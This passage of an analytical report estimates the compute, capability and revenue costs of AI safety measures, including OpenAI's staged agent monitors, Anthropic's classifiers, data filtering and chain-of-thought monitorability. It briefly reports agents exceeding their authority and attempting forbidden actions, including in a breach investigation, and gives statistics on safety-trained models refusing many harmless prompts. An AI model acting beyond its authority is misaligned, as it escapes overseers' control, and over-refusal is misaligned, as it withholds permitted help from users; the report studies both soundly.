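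OpenAI has not published the share of its compute that it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can only calculate a range for the cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the inference it covers, monitoring inference worth a tenth of that amount would cost about $1bn over a full year, and monitoring half would cost $5bn.

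Older figures suggest how much a monitor's share of total compute spending depends on the mix of workloads. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $3bn for training, $1.8bn for inference and $1bn for research. A monitor that added 20% to all the inference spending would have cost $360m, or 6% of the $5.8bn total. Epoch's later documentation puts OpenAI's cloud spending that year at $6.8bn, which would lower the share to 5%. Both totals predate the boom in agents, which OpenAI now monitors.

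OpenAI has been expanding its monitoring. Before the Hugging Face incident, it mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their reinforcement learning runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August OpenAI added all inference with tools by Astra. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring also covers internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Even if the overhead rate stayed at 20%, these additions could multiply the compute that monitoring uses.

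According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, in August that the cost was for internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched Astra with a monitor on all tool-using inference by outside customers. It said the monitor came "with significant compute cost" but gave no percentage. The August statement was about internal research, so it doesn't settle who pays for monitoring customers' traffic.

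### How a monitor gets cheaper

A monitor that reads everything with a large model is expensive. Developers reduce the cost by putting a cheap check first and using the expensive one only on whatever the cheap check flags. For a system with three stages, the overhead rate is

c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of each stage as a share of the inference it examines, and f₂ and f₃ are the shares of all inference that reach the second and third stages.

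OpenAI's system works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use that looked suspicious, and investigative agents can read the full record. OpenAI has not published how much compute each stage uses, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the detectors add 1% to the compute used for the original work. They send 10% of the activity to reviewers, which use 60% as much compute as the inference they review, adding 6%. A further stage receives 1% of the activity and uses five times as much compute as the original work on that activity, adding 5%. The total overhead is 12%. If the detectors flag twice as much activity, and twice as much then reaches the last stage, the overhead rises to 23%.

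The overhead depends on how often something looks suspicious, which may be one reason OpenAI's overhead varies between workloads. A model that often attempts forbidden actions will take more compute to monitor than a well-behaved one, even with the same monitor. A developer can also reduce the overhead by raising the threshold for suspicion, but that means less monitoring, so the overheads before and after the change are not for the same safety measure.

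Anthropic has published figures for an earlier system and its successor. Its Constitutional Classifiers are programs that screen conversations for harmful content, one checking what the user writes and another the model's answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design for running language models, summarises Anthropic's results and gives the inference overhead as 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases its estimate of the overhead on the number of tokens each classifier reads and writes. The researchers averaged the lengths of the questions and answers in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For classifiers that reason in writing before they decide, they also counted the reasoning tokens.

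As a simplified version of the calculation, suppose the main model costs $4 per million tokens to read and $20 per million to write. An exchange with a 1,000-token question and a 300-token answer then costs one cent. Two classifiers that read at $1 per million, one for the question and one for the answer, cost 0.13 cents, an overhead of 13%. If each classifier also writes 100 tokens of reasoning at $5 per million, the cost rises to 0.23 cents and the overhead to 23%. Anthropic's output classifiers avoid this extra cost because they write no tokens.

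The overhead also depends on the mix of reading and writing in the traffic. At these prices, without the written reasoning, it would be close to 25% for exchanges that are nearly all reading and close to 5% for those that are nearly all writing. An overhead measured on chatbot conversations may therefore be wrong for agents, which read long files and write short commands.

Anthropic's newer system uses much less compute. *Exstill* gives its overhead as roughly 1% of compute on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, one of Anthropic's larger models. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the saving comes from probes, which are small detectors that read the model's own internal activity. The model has already done most of the calculation a probe needs, so the probe adds very little compute. Only the exchanges that a probe flags go to a separate classifier, which accounts for nearly all the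 remaining overhead.

In one test, the combined system used a hundredth of the compute that a small classifier used to check every exchange alone, and it was harder to get past. If the separate classifier used almost all of that compute, and flagged exchanges were of average length, roughly one exchange in a hundred reached it.

The drop in overhead from 23.7% to 1%, a factor of about 24, doesn't measure efficiency gains alone, because the two percentages are relative to different models. The first dates from January 2025, before Opus 4.0 existed. A classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute, so the saving from better design could be larger or smaller than a factor of 24. Still, the drop is large enough that a developer who quoted the 2025 figure as the overhead of screening today would badly overstate it.

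OpenAI's 20% overhead and Anthropic's 1% are for different measures, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI uses more compute than it needs. Anthropic's classifiers screen exchanges for harmful content. OpenAI's system looks for agents that exceed their authority, which can require reading a long sequence of reasoning and actions before the problem becomes clear. No published figure compares how much compute the two use on the same workload.

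Running a safety check after the user has received an answer shortens the wait but uses the same number of chip-hours. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes does this with Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons through a written safety policy before judging content that smaller classifiers have selected. Running the check later also lets the company move the work to hours when its chips are less busy.

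### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, such as detailed biology that might help someone make a weapon. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, estimated that such filtering takes less than 1% of the compute used for training. Their filter uses a list of terms to pick out documents that might be a problem, and a small classifier then reads only those.

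Classifying training documents takes little compute because running a small model on a document takes far less than training a large one on it. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as running it on that token, because training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter (the numbers that training changes). Suppose a classifier has 0.1 billion parameters and the model in training has 7 billion. Classifying every document then takes 0.1 ÷ (3 × 7), or about 0.5%, of the training compute. If only a tenth of the documents reach the classifier, the share is 0.05%. With a model ten times larger and the same data, the share falls by a factor of ten, because the classifier doesn't need to grow with the model.

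Data filtering is one of the few measures whose share of compute should shrink as models grow. The low published rate assumes that the developer filters before training. If a company decides afterwards that a topic should have been left out, filtering it out requires a new pretraining run. For a $1bn run, filtering beforehand would cost less than $10m at the published rate, while filtering afterwards would cost about $1bn plus the delay.

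The percentage also leaves out the staff time needed to decide what counts as dangerous and to check the filter's mistakes, which is a one-off that a developer can spread over several models. It doesn't include any loss of capability from useful knowledge the filter removes either.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's investigation of the breach is a rare case where a company disclosed how much compute it used and outsiders estimated the price. Two OpenAI employees said at a security conference in August that the company had used 3 million GPU hours to find out what its agents had done (a GPU is the type of chip that most AI companies use). Its models had scanned more than 7 billion logs. Three AI infrastructure experts valued the compute at between $4m and $15m, with $7m as a likely figure, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026).

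Dividing by the 3 million hours gives a price of $1.33 to $5 per GPU hour. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the type of chip. The low figure assumes Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the high figure assumes Blackwell chips, which do more in an hour. If a Blackwell chip is worth 2.53 H100s, as a GB200 is, $5 per hour comes to about $2 per H100-equivalent hour, much closer to the low figure. A count of GPU hours that doesn't specify the chip can therefore be off by a factor of two or more, even when everyone agrees on prices.

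The investigation used a small share of OpenAI's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That fleet could do 3 million H100 hours of work in less than two hours, or in about four and a half hours if the 3 million hours were on GB200s. The fleet has grown since, so the true share is smaller.

A later article, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI can know how much it spent in total. The estimate covers the chips but not the salaries of the people involved, the outside firms that helped, or any work after the conference. Some of the spending also belongs in the baseline, because a company that had broken into another firm's systems, was preparing to sell shares and faced legal questions would have investigated anyway, although perhaps with fewer chips.

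### Chips left idle

A halt uses no extra compute. Its cost is the work that the chips would have done.

The invented company spends about $82m a day on compute, and the training run it halts uses 10% of that, or $8.2m a day. A 14-day halt ties up about $115m of compute. If the company moves half the chips to equally useful work, it loses about $58m.

The replacement work is usually less useful, or the company would have been doing it already. If that work is worth only 80% as much per chip-hour and the company reuses half the chips, it recovers 40% of the $115m and loses $69m. If the run would have stopped for 6 of the 14 days anyway to replace network equipment, the measure caused only 8 days of idleness. Those 8 days cost $66m with no reuse, or $33m if half the chips do equally useful work.

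The share of OpenAI's chips that stood idle during its two-week pause in reinforcement learning training is unknown. The company's planned spending of $50bn a year comes to about $1.9bn over two weeks. If the halted training had used a tenth of OpenAI's compute and none of those chips had found other work, the pause would have tied up about $190m. At that share, the real figure is likely to be lower, since smaller training runs and other research carried on and may have used some of the chips. It could be higher if the halted runs took a larger share.

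The measure continued to affect compute use after the pause ended. On 18 August OpenAI said that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first. A workload that waits weeks for its new environment frees chips, which sit idle unless the company has other jobs ready to run on them.

Monitors can also leave chips idle. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The invented company's large run uses about $340,000 of compute an hour, so a two-hour pause over a false alarm would tie up nearly $700,000. Twenty such pauses a year would add $14m, which is small beside a $1.5bn monitoring bill, but one every day would add about $250m a year. The 20% overhead presumably excludes this cost, since it measures the compute that monitoring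 itself uses.

### Rental price and opportunity cost

The calculations so far have valued a chip-hour at the rental price the company pays. This is right if the company can easily rent more chips to replace those the safety measure takes, because research and customer work then carry on as before and the measure costs exactly the extra rent.

Chips have recently been hard to get. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU hour had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15bn a year for all of one data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. Dividing $15bn by the first data centre's chips alone gives at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of the second data centre, but Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

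When a company can't rent more chips at any reasonable price, a safety measure takes them from other work. The measure's cost is then the opportunity cost of the chips, meaning the value of the work they would have done, which can be well above the rent. Suppose a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and the company's least valuable job earns or saves $3 per chip-hour, while the next one is worth $5. A small monitor displaces only the $3 job. A larger one displaces all of that job and part of the $5 job, so the cost per chip-hour rises with the size of the measure. Using the average value of the company's work would overstate the cost of a small measure, because the company would give up its least valuable job first.

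Forlini noted that OpenAI may have moved chips from its research budget to the investigation rather than paying for additional ones. In that case the investigation added nothing to OpenAI's bills, and the $4m to $15m is a proxy for the value of the research the chips would otherwise have done, which could have been higher. An OpenAI engineer at the conference said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", which suggests that at least some of the cost was displaced research.

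By contrast, a monitor that runs overnight on machines that would otherwise be idle costs little more than the electricity, even if the company pays rent on them all day. But a developer that could rent out its spare chips gives up that income. xAI, for example, let its data centre to Anthropic, so those chips had another use. For a two-week halt, though, finding a tenant and moving their work would probably take too long.

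Rent can be calculated at the price in an old contract or at today's price. If the invented company signed its contracts before a 30% rise, the $115m of compute tied up by the halt would cost about $150m to replace now. Today's price is the right one for a decision about the future, because it is what the company would pay for more chips or could receive for the ones it has.

Valuing compute at the developer's own API prices gives a much higher figure. Companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, and some value their internal use at the same rate. OpenAI has reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. OpenAI's margin on compute had reached 70% by late 2025, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites. If that is 70% of the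 price, $600 of inference cost the company about $180 in chips. At API prices, the investigation of the breach, which used perhaps $7m of compute, would have cost a customer about $23m.

API prices are the right way to value a chip only if the safety measure forces the company to turn customers away. Even then, some customers would wait or buy a cheaper service from the same company, so the company would not lose all of the revenue. If it turns no one away, using API prices inflates a monitor's cost by more than three times. Adding the lost sales to the rent would also count the same chips twice, because the company would have had to pay the rent to make the sales.

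How long a measure lasts helps determine whether to value its compute at rent or at opportunity cost. A sudden halt takes chips the company already has, and the company cannot rent more in time to replace the lost work. Opportunity cost is therefore the right measure for the invented company's halt, and $58m is a reasonable estimate only if the halted training was worth about as much per chip-hour as the rent. If it was worth twice the rent, and half the chips did other work during the halt worth no more than the rent, the loss would be about $173m.

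The monitor also takes chips away from other work in its first months, but because it will run for years, the company can include it in its next order of chips. After that, the cost is the rent on the additional chips at whatever price the company can get. That is $1.5bn a year at the old price and $1.95bn if the 30% rise lasts. The company can also make the monitor cheaper, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. If a better first stage cut the overhead from 20% to 5%, monitoring the same $7.5bn of inference would cost $375m a year at the old price.

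## Capability: measuring what a model loses on tests

The last effect of the invented company's safety measure is a slightly lower test score for the model it releases. Developers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. The benchmark delta is the difference in score between a model with a safety measure and the same model without it. Small deltas are hard to tell apart from chance, and large ones depend heavily on which model and tests are used.

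### Running the comparison

To measure a delta, a developer makes both versions from one model and keeps everything else the same, including the rest of the training, the question wording, the available tools, the time limits and the number of attempts.

Suppose two versions of a model, one with the safety measure and one without, answer the same 1,000 questions. The version without the measure gets 700 right and the safer version gets 690, a loss of one percentage point. The safer version fails 45 questions that the other solves and solves 35 that the other fails, so their results differ on 8% of the questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.75 points to a gain of 0.75, so the company can't tell from this test whether the measure reduced the model's capability.

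The comparison would be even less precise if the two versions answered different questions. In a paired comparison, both versions take the same test, and questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with models shrunk to cost less to run, puts the standard deviation per question at √d for a paired comparison, where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree, and at √(2p(1 − p)) for an unpaired one, where p is the accuracy. In the example these are 0.28 and 0.65.

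The same reasoning gives the number of questions a developer needs. According to *PolyRoute* (2026), a paper on a multilingual benchmark, the smallest difference that a paired test with n questions can reliably detect is about 3.42√(d/n). This assumes a 1% chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Solving for n gives the following numbers.

| Share of questions on which the versions disagree | To detect a 1-point loss | To detect a 3-point loss |
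|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,500 | 390 |
| 6% | 7,000 | 780 |
| 12% | 14,000 | 1,600 |
| 25% | 29,000 | 3,200 |

With 8% disagreement, the invented company needs about 9,400 questions to detect a one-point loss if both versions answer the same questions, or about 49,000 for each version if they answer different ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests doing this calculation before running a test, to decide whether it is worth running. Many well-known tests are far too small to detect a one-point loss. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives 66 tasks for the benchmark of that name, which tests agents on software work, so each is worth 1.5 points.

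A model can also give different answers to the same question. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point loss by the standard used in the table would take about 53 runs of each version. More runs reduce this noise, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

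Training is random too. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values produce slightly different models, so the one with safety training may score lower by chance. *PolyRoute* advises anyone claiming a gain of a few points to repeat the training several times, and the same advice makes sense for a claimed loss. A large developer will rarely repeat the training of its main model because of the cost, but it can do so with a smaller one.

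Published error margins may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a reported margin of ±1 point should be ±2. The same paper compares a model with itself on two separate sets of answers, a check that would work here too. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.

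A company that runs enough tests will almost certainly find an apparent loss, even if the safety measure changes nothing. With 20 independent tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

It is also a mistake to treat an undetected loss as no loss. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways to improve a model's answers, reports 95% confidence intervals of ±2.6 to ±6.3 points for paired tests with 150 questions. A test of that size can show "no significant difference" when the true loss is several points. To support a claim that a measure lowers a score by less than one point, the whole 90% confidence interval should lie within one point of zero. If the paired results disagree on 8% of questions, that takes at least 2,200 questions, even when the measured difference is exactly zero.

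### Early losses and gains

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported some of the first measurements in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested a mild measure, either placing 14 example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each request or briefly training the model to behave as if the examples were there. On two tests of Python programming, the examples made small models noticeably worse but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the examples lowered scores slightly at every model size. The researchers cautioned that more intensive measures might reduce performance more.

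Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a stronger measure. People compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used these judgments to reward the model during training. Small models lost accuracy on average across seven tests. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models gained accuracy when the tests included no worked examples, and scored about the same when they did. The training also improved models already specialised in programming, presumably because it made them better at following instructions. These gains are negative safety taxes, at least relative to the models before this training. The researchers warn in a footnote that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

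OpenAI found losses in a larger model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on reading comprehension, choosing the sensible ending to a passage, and translating French into English. They reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on the passage-ending test but still scored below it on translation and two reading tests.

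The extra updates thus replaced part of the capability loss with a small amount of additional compute. The final reinforcement learning run of the largest model, including these updates, used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The fix therefore added less than 1.7% to the compute of pretraining. As Bai and colleagues point out, InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests, so its losses came mostly from teaching the model to follow instructions.

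### Reasoning models

Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning or examples of good reasoning, and later safety training can damage the skill. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the set five times. They did this once with SafeChain, whose responses contain long reasoning, and once with DirectRefusal, whose responses give a short, fixed thought and then refuse. They then measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), and how often the model gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions. All figures are percentages.

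| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's average accuracy by 7.09 points. Training with DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91 points, leaving the model weaker than before it learned to reason. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so an estimate that counted only compute would have put the cost at a few dollars.

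The average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 MATH-500 problems. SafeChain's 10-point loss on the AIME amounts to three problems, but it accounts for almost half of the 7.09-point average loss. Judging by the scores, the GPQA set had 198 questions, so the loss would be 5.2 points if every question counted equally. The choice of average cannot explain the much larger loss from DirectRefusal.

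Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same original model. Both lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one of them, a DeepSeek model, lost only 1.01 points, or two questions, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that this loss was smaller because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points with SafeChain without becoming safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

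The SafeChain paper reported that training on its dataset could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues dispute this. Later studies mostly support a trade-off between safety and reasoning but disagree about its causes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarises several of them, including one in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, whereas the short examples in *Safety Tax* did by far the most damage to reasoning. Another approach keeps the parameters that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training.

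*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such fixes reduce the loss, though a slight one remains. It also defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that a loss always occurs, but Bai and colleagues found gains.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest opposing claim, that their method effectively eliminates the tax. Training changes a model's weights in small steps. Their method trains for safety and reasoning together, and when a safety step would make reasoning worse, it removes the conflicting part. If a step would move the weights 3 units in a harmless direction and 1 unit in a direction that damages reasoning, the method keeps only the 3. The guarantee against damaging reasoning is approximate, since it ignores smaller effects that build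 up over many steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

With the new method, the average score on five tests went from 45.94 to 47.39 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.50 to 64.82 for one with 7 billion, and from 73.35 to 73.84 for one with 14 billion. One problem on the AIME, one of the five tests, moves the average by 0.67 points, about as much as the 7-billion model lost. The older methods in the same comparison lowered the 7-billion model's average by 2.0 to 5.6 points. This supports the claim that the new method does less damage, although its inventors ran the comparison.

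The loss was larger than average on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.76 to 33.73. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.63 to 85.29 on the only general test reported for it.

Sun and colleagues also define the safety tax as zero whenever a score goes up. A measure with no real effect might by chance add 2 points on one test and take 2 points off another. Its average delta is zero, but applying their definition to each test and averaging the results gives a tax of 1 point. Averaging signed deltas avoids this problem and also counts any real gains.

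### Refusing harmless requests

A safety-trained model can solve as many mathematics problems as before and still be less useful because it now refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Mathematics and science benchmarks rarely contain such requests, so researchers measure over-refusal with separate sets of harmless prompts.

Sun and colleagues used three such sets. The table gives the average share of harmless prompts that each version of the model refused and its average score on two safety tests, where 100 is best.

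| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.67% | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 2.00% | 59.32 |
| STAR-1 | 35.00% | 94.26 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.67% | 97.05 |
| SAVeR², no training against over-refusal | 47.67% | 98.99 |
| SAVeR², with training against over-refusal | 22.33% | 96.05 |

The added training halved SAVeR²'s over-refusal but lowered its safety score by about three points. The model still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as it had before any safety training. The near-zero loss on reasoning tests was probably measured on the version that refused almost half of the harmless prompts, because the safety scores reported for the 7-billion-parameter model match that version. If so, anyone looking only at the reasoning scores would miss most of the loss.

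These rates are much higher than customers would see, because researchers wrote the prompts to resemble dangerous ones. If one in 100 of the invented company's requests is of this kind, an increase from 4.67% to 22.33% would mean refusing about one more request in every 570, and an increase to 47.67% would mean about one more in every 230. A better estimate would use a sample of real requests, with people judging which refusals were mistakes. The company should also test the complete product, since a classifier that screens conversations can refuse harmless requests too.

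Refusals affect scores on some ordinary benchmarks. Terminal-Bench reports that the errors remaining in version 4.0 are largely refusals and answers that exceeded the length limit. It counts a refused task as a failure, so safety training may account for part of a model's lower score, even if the model could have done the work.

### Converting points into days

A point on a test means little to a manager deciding whether to accept a loss, but the loss might mean more when converted into time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises by about 15 points a year. If the invented company's measure lowers its new model's score by half a point, the loss is one thirtieth of a year's progress, or about 12 days.

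The best models take 12 days to improve by the amount lost. The company still launches on the planned date, but its model is only as capable as one from 12 days earlier on the trend. If the company's own models improve by only 10 points a year, it would need about 18 days to make up the loss itself.

The index has its own scale, so a half-point loss on it differs from a loss of half a percentage point on one test. To use the conversion, the company has to run enough of the index's benchmarks on both versions to place each version on that scale. Any error in the scores becomes an error in days. If the loss is half a point, give or take one point, the estimate is 12 days, give or take 24, so there may have been no loss at all.

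The rate of progress matters just as much. A later Epoch AI estimate is 14 points a year, which makes a half-point loss equal to a delay of 13 days. Epoch AI also found that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so at the earlier pace it would have equaled about 23 days. If progress slows, the same loss will mean a longer delay.

A loss can recur with every model without accumulating. If each new model scores half a point less than it would have without the measure, the company stays about 12 days behind. But if each generation loses another half point on top of its predecessor's loss, the gap after four generations is two points, or about 49 days.

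### Converting points into compute

Leike proposes expressing a lost score as the extra inference compute needed to regain it. This requires testing both versions of the model at several levels of compute. Suppose the original model scores 64% with one unit of compute per question, while the safer version scores 62% with one unit, 63% with two and 65% with four. Linear interpolation between the last two results suggests that the safer version would need three units to reach 64%, so the tax is 200%.

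A two-point loss can therefore take a lot of extra compute to make up. If the original model's true score were 63% instead of 64%, the tax would be 100%, so a one-point measurement error can double the estimate. If the safer version could not reach 64% with any amount of compute, the tax would have no finite value. The compute needed to recover a lost point also differs by task, because repeated attempts help much more when a model can check which of its answers is right.

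OpenAI has applied a similar idea to the choice between large and small models. A monitor can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from what it sees. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to about 100 times. OpenAI trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, then tested each with different amounts of reasoning.

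A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more inference compute, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

Suppose a large model uses 5 units of compute per token and writes 1,000 tokens, which takes 5,000 units. The small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 8,000 tokens to reach the same score, which takes 8,000 units. The monitorability tax is the extra 3,000 units, or 60%.

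OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. If the company in the example spent the same 8,000 units on the large model, that model could write 1,600 tokens and might score two points higher than the small one. The tax is two points, because the compute is equal. The 60% and the two points are alternative measures of the tax on the same choice, so adding them would be wrong. Neither includes waiting time, which OpenAI left out of its analysis. Even if the small model writes tokens three times as fast, its answer takes almost three times as long.

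OpenAI trained each model only once, and it noted that the medium-sized model's results didn't fit the pattern of the others, possibly by chance. It also measured capability only on subjects close to the training tasks, so the tax could be quite different in other kinds of work.

Later research suggests that better training can lower the tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with models that had learned to reason in fewer tokens, which saves compute but makes the reasoning less informative to a monitor. Further training recovered part of the lost monitorability but reduced the savings. The share of monitorability recovered and the share of savings kept generally added up to more than 100%, which is better than a one-for-one trade.

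*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between monitorability and test scores in small models, and the direction of the link varied by model and subject. One highly monitorable version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model did much worse on the tests. A monitorability tax measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about the tax on another.

### Saturated tests, raw baselines and test set-ups

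Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it is saturated and can barely show a loss. Suppose both versions of a model solve the 900 easy questions on a 1,000-question test, but the original solves 60 of the 100 hard ones and the safer version solves 57. The safer version solves 5% fewer hard questions, which customers who need the model for hard work would notice, but its total score is only 0.3 points lower. Terminal-Bench dropped saturated tasks in version 4.0, going from 74 tasks to 66. If a safety measure makes a model fail three more of the remaining tasks, its score falls by 4.1 points on the old version and 4.5 on the new one.

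A baseline from too early in training can hide the capability a model loses to safety training, as the comparison of InstructGPT with the raw GPT-3 showed. Huang and colleagues found that the SafeChain model scored 7.09 points below the reasoning model it came from, but 15.55 points above the same model before reasoning training. A developer using the earlier model as its baseline could report a large negative safety tax. The gains that Bai and colleagues found may come partly from this effect, since their baseline was the raw pretrained model. They also trained models for helpfulness alone, which would be better baselines for measuring the capability lost to harmlessness training.

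*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) first trained a model to follow instructions, then measured how much capability it lost during reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore excludes the benefits of the instruction training.

The set-up of a test can also change scores more than the safety measure does. Askell and colleagues found that changing the format of the Lambada test moved scores much more than their example conversations did. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that server configuration can change agents' scores by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the leading models.

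The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can have a far larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026): 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. This 37.2-point difference is larger than the loss from DirectRefusal, and it involved no safety measure.

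A developer that tested its original model with one harness and the safer version with another could get almost any delta by choosing the harnesses. Using the same harness for both removes that problem, but the choice of harness still matters. At a score of 99.9% the test is saturated, so it might not show a small loss of capability that was clear with the standard harness. The developer should therefore report the delta with each harness that customers are likely to use.

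Some safety measures change the set-up a model runs in. If the invented company's monitor slows an agent down by 10%, the agent may score just as well on a test with generous time limits but fail several more tasks when the limits are tight. The test should therefore include the monitor and use the time limits that customers would set.

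## Revenue: what a later or weaker model loses in the market

The invented company expects its safety measure to delay the new model's launch by 8 days and lower the model's score by about half a point. Both could cost it sales. The crudest way to estimate the cost of a delay is to multiply revenue per day by days of delay. If the company expects to sell $180m a day once the new model is out, the estimate for 8 days is $1.44bn.

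That estimate is usually far too high because it leaves out revenue from the old model, which stays on sale and brings in $150m a day. The delay costs only the extra $30m a day that the new model would have added, or $240m in total, a sixth of the crude estimate.

The crude method would also overstate the cost of Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training, because customers can still buy every model the company has already released during those weeks. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi. That is about $183m a day, so the method would put the cost of the delay at $7.7bn.

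Some sales are also postponed rather than lost. A law firm that wants the new model to summarise an archive of old contracts can do the job 8 days later, but a shop that wants it to answer customers' questions can't go back and answer last week's. If a quarter of the extra sales are only postponed, the loss falls from $240m to about $180m.

Postponed sales may bring in slightly less money because prices are falling. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. At a steady rate, that is a fall of about 4% every 8 days.

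### The logit model

To estimate the extra $30m a day, the company needs a market-share model, a formula that predicts how customers divide among sellers from the quality and price of what each offers. A common choice is the logit model. It gives every option a weight, and an option's share of the market is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

sᵢ = wᵢ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

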